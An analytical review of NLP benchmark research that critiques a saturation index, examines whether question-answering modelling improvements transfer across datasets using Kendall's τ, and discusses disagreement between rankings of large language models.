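Experiments on one dataset can't show whether harder datasets in general measure systems better or cause progress. Akhtar and colleagues studied measurement across 60 text benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, DROP, RACE, QuALITY and ANLI. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying whether harder datasets cause progress. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, they tested whether ideas that raise scores on one question-answering benchmark also raise them on others.

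### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues take the five best models on a benchmark and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the gap that chance could produce. For a score *s* on a test with *n* questions, they put the standard error at

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*^0.5).

The textbook formula divides by *n* itself, so this version treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. They then express the gap in standard errors, *R*, and convert it into an index, *S*:

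*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²)

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very low" if *S* is below 0.01, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best scores 91%. The standard error of the gap is √((0.93 × 0.07 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 100), or 0.038. *R* is 0.02/0.038 = 0.52 and *S* is 0.76, so saturation is "high". If the formula used the full 10,000 instead of 100, *R* would be 5.2 and *S* almost zero, so saturation would be "very low".

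Akhtar and colleagues reduced the influence of *n* because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise always look unsaturated. This is a reasonable worry, but the exponent of 0.5 is a compromise rather than an estimate of any particular source of error. When they used the full *n* instead, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept their label. Their order from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

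They give details for five benchmarks. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S* | *S* with the full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

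Using the full *n* would cause a different problem. If five models were equally good and made independent errors, chance alone would typically put the top scorer about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the lowest. *S* would then be about 0.08, which counts as "low" saturation, even though the scores could not distinguish the models.

The index also can't show whether scores are near a benchmark's true ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, though its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench has the same label as MATH-500, where the top five models all score above 98%.

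### Age, size and authorship

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Akhtar and colleagues compared them by age, size and construction method.

They report that larger tests saturate less, and they advise benchmark makers to write more questions. The advice is sound, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. But part of the finding comes from the formula. If the top scores stay at 93% and 91%, *S* falls from 0.92 to 0.42 when the test grows from 1,000 questions to 100,000.

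Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. If the three age groups were about equal in size, the difference amounts to two or three benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues still call age a strong predictor, partly because a regression that includes it fits their saturation index closely. That close fit is weak evidence because the regression uses about ten properties and only 60 benchmarks.

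The selection of benchmarks may also hide some of the effect of age. Most had to appear in at least five reports by AI developers between 2022 and 2025, and all needed a reasonably current leaderboard. These criteria excluded old tests that developers had already abandoned, such as CNN/Daily Mail, and kept the ones people still found useful.

Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, that could have been chance. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, four picked at random would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time. The study therefore can't support its advice that keeping questions private won't protect a benchmark in the long term on its own, though the advice may be right. The comparison of answer formats is stronger because it covers 28 multiple-choice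 or similar benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones of similar age. It also found no meaningful difference.

Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. This is the most encouraging result for anyone building a harder dataset, but the effect of expert authorship is hard to separate from the effect of when the benchmarks were made. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and later benchmark makers may have learned from earlier mistakes.

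Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a theoretical reason why expert questions might last longer. In their model, the power of a question to separate the best systems is

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become predictable. The function *φ* is largest at zero, when difficulty and ability match. A question loses its value as systems improve, but one that is far too hard for every system has no value yet. Esposito and Zhang assume that only a small number of experts can write questions near the limit of what the best systems can do, so replacing old questions becomes steadily more expensive.

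That assumption is plausible for advanced science or mathematics. It is less plausible for reading, because Sugawara and colleagues found their largest gaps between people and models on questions that crowdworkers wrote about children's stories. But those models date from before 2023, and crowdworkers might find it much harder to write questions that produce such gaps today.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend renewing tests regularly and mention Dynabench as an example of a resistant design. Their 60 benchmarks did not include Dynabench, but they did include LiveBench, which had an index of 0.99 despite regular updates.

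### Whether the same ideas help everywhere

Miller and colleagues took systems already trained on SQuAD and tested them on new texts, where they scored lower. Liu and colleagues instead compared modelling approaches, each a network design together with a way of training it. They retrained each approach on every benchmark and tested it on that benchmark's questions. They used 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020, 32 benchmarks and six training settings, for a total of 3,840 runs.

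The table shows exact-match scores for five of the approaches.

| Approach | SQuAD | DROP | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| FusionNet | 72.9 | 57.8 | 57.7 | 59.6 |
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.0 | 74.1 | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.1 | 78.6 | 68.2 | 73.0 |

To measure agreement between two benchmarks, Liu and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares the approaches two at a time. If *C* pairs come out in the same order on both benchmarks and *D* pairs in the opposite order, then

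τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Five approaches make ten pairs, nine of which are in the same order on SQuAD and DROP. Only FusionNet and BERT-base swap places, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Across all 20 approaches, τ was 0.92 between SQuAD and HotpotQA, 0.84 between SQuAD and Natural Questions, and 0.77 between SQuAD and DROP. The lowest value among the six benchmarks with human-written questions was 0.69, between DROP and Natural Questions. Liu and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high. Only three pairs fall below 0.8, and all of them involve DROP.

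The advantage of pre-trained language models accounts for part of this agreement. Ten of the approaches use one and ten do not. If two benchmarks both ranked the pre-trained approaches above the others but ordered the approaches randomly within each group, τ would still average 0.53. But the published scores also agree within the pre-trained group, where τ between SQuAD and each of NewsQA, Natural Questions, DROP and HotpotQA is between 0.78 and 0.91. ALBERT-xxlarge came first on all six benchmarks.

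The versions of DROP and HotpotQA in this experiment were also less distinctive than the originals. Liu and colleagues used the MRQA versions, in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. This excludes the DROP questions that require addition or subtraction, which the dataset's creators had built a network to answer. The HotpotQA passages averaged 232 tokens, about the length of two short paragraphs, so they evidently did not include the eight distractors.

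### Agreement with artificial tests

Some automatically generated benchmarks ranked the modelling approaches in about the same order as SQuAD did. The rank correlation (τ) with SQuAD was 0.85 and 0.88 on the two parts of the Children's Book Test, higher than for DROP. Kaushik and Lipton found that a network could answer about half of the Children's Book Test questions without the passage. Liu and colleagues made guessing harder by removing the answer options, but their result still suggests that a flawed dataset can identify good modelling ideas.

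Researchers were already retiring CNN in 2016, but years later it could still separate systems, and it ranked them much as SQuAD did (τ = 0.82). RoBERTa-large scored 86.8% on it, far above the ceiling of about 75% that Chen, Bolton and Manning had estimated from 100 questions. Either their sample contained unusually many bad questions or later models had learned how the software's mistakes affected the answer key.

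ReCoRD, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles, shows a drawback of making a dataset harder. It excludes every question that a strong network without pre-training answered correctly. BiDAF and FusionNet, which are 5.5 points apart on SQuAD, both scored 30.9% on ReCoRD. The ReCoRD ranking had little relation to the SQuAD ranking for approaches weaker than the filtering network, but the two agreed well for stronger approaches.

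Liu and colleagues then tested how little a dataset needs to reproduce SQuAD's ranking. They built one from passages of 150 random words. To make a question, software took up to ten words around the answer, replaced some with related words, shuffled them slightly and dropped a few. One question reads "Pigs corncrake XXXXX 286 airmanship Kition gracious Modernism Raul", and the missing word is "chop". The ten older approaches ranked in much the same order as on SQuAD, with a τ of 0.78 by the published scores. But pre-training was no help on this task: RoBERTa-large scored 0.5%, compared with 64.7% for FusionNet.

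Another artificial dataset worked for both groups. Its passages list facts from Wikidata, a public database, in fragments such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut". The questions use different names for the same people and relations, so a model has to match the question "Rachel Carson Award honor received by XXXXX" to the passage's "Mae C. Jemison award received Rachel Carson Award". The published scores give a τ of 0.86 with SQuAD across all 20 approaches, although the dataset contains no ordinary sentences.

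The agreement between benchmarks is good evidence that the improvements were not tricks that work only on SQuAD. But it is poor evidence that models got better at reading, because two datasets would also agree if the same shortcut worked on both. Liu and colleagues think the artificial datasets worked because they reward recognising paraphrases and shared words, which also helps on the human-written tests.

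Some datasets ranked the approaches differently from SQuAD. On the simplest bAbI tasks, which ask where a person is after a few movements, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%, but SpanBERT-large, which ranked second on SQuAD, scored only 61%. A benchmark has to be hard enough that approaches score differently on it.

### What agreement implies for harder datasets

If researchers in those years had worked on HotpotQA instead of SQuAD, they would have preferred nearly the same approaches among these 20, which weakens the claim that a harder dataset redirects research. A smaller dataset would also have done almost as well. When Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to 20,000, the ranking of the approaches correlated with the ranking on the full version at τ = 0.94.

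*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study by Liu and colleagues as finding no need for more question-answering datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the improvements they studied hold broadly. That narrower conclusion is the right one, because their 20 approaches had all been tested on SQuAD when first published. Ideas that failed on SQuAD might never have been published, and the sample would not include ideas for different kinds of question. DROP's arithmetic network, for example, does sums, which SQuAD-style networks could not do.

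The study shows how researchers would have chosen among existing ideas, but not which new ideas another dataset would have prompted. It suggests that a new dataset is more likely to redirect research if it requires something existing systems cannot produce at all than if it only makes the questions harder.

### Rankings of large language models

Agreement is less reliable among large language models, which developers usually test without further training. Perlitz and colleagues analysed more than 50 benchmarks and found that two of them often agree across a wide range of models but disagree about the best few. They write that the top three models almost never match. This is partly expected, because models of similar quality have similar scores and small errors can change their order. Agreement also depends heavily on which models are included. Between two tests of chatbots, τ ranged from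 about 0.65 to 0.99 across different sets of models.

Unequal preparation is another reason for disagreement. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that developers increasingly include material relevant to common tests in pre-training. This differs from contamination because the material need not contain any test questions, but it can make one model look better than another that was just trained on less of it.

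In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training questions, then compared the rankings.

| Average τ | Models as released | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs within question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
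| A set of Google search questions without passages, against all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

After fine-tuning, model rankings agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning generally ranked higher afterward. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics tests, using a method that needs no training set.

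If a new reading benchmark ranks language models differently from an old one, the difference may come from the models' training rather than from a new ability the benchmark has uncovered. However, Zhang and colleagues used models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a range wide enough to make agreement between rankings easier, and none of the models was among the strongest of its time. They also excluded six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. Someone choosing a model to use as it is may also care more about its current performance than its performance after fine-tuning.

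*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes using a benchmark's average τ with others in its field as one measure of its quality. But a low value may mean either that a benchmark is badly made or that it tests something the others miss. DROP would come last by this measure among the six human-written benchmarks that Liu and colleagues compared, with an average of 0.78, although work on it had led its creators to develop a new kind of network. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of 56 benchmarks in which safety tests for the same concept often agreed only weakly. At least some of those tests probably did not measure what their names suggested.
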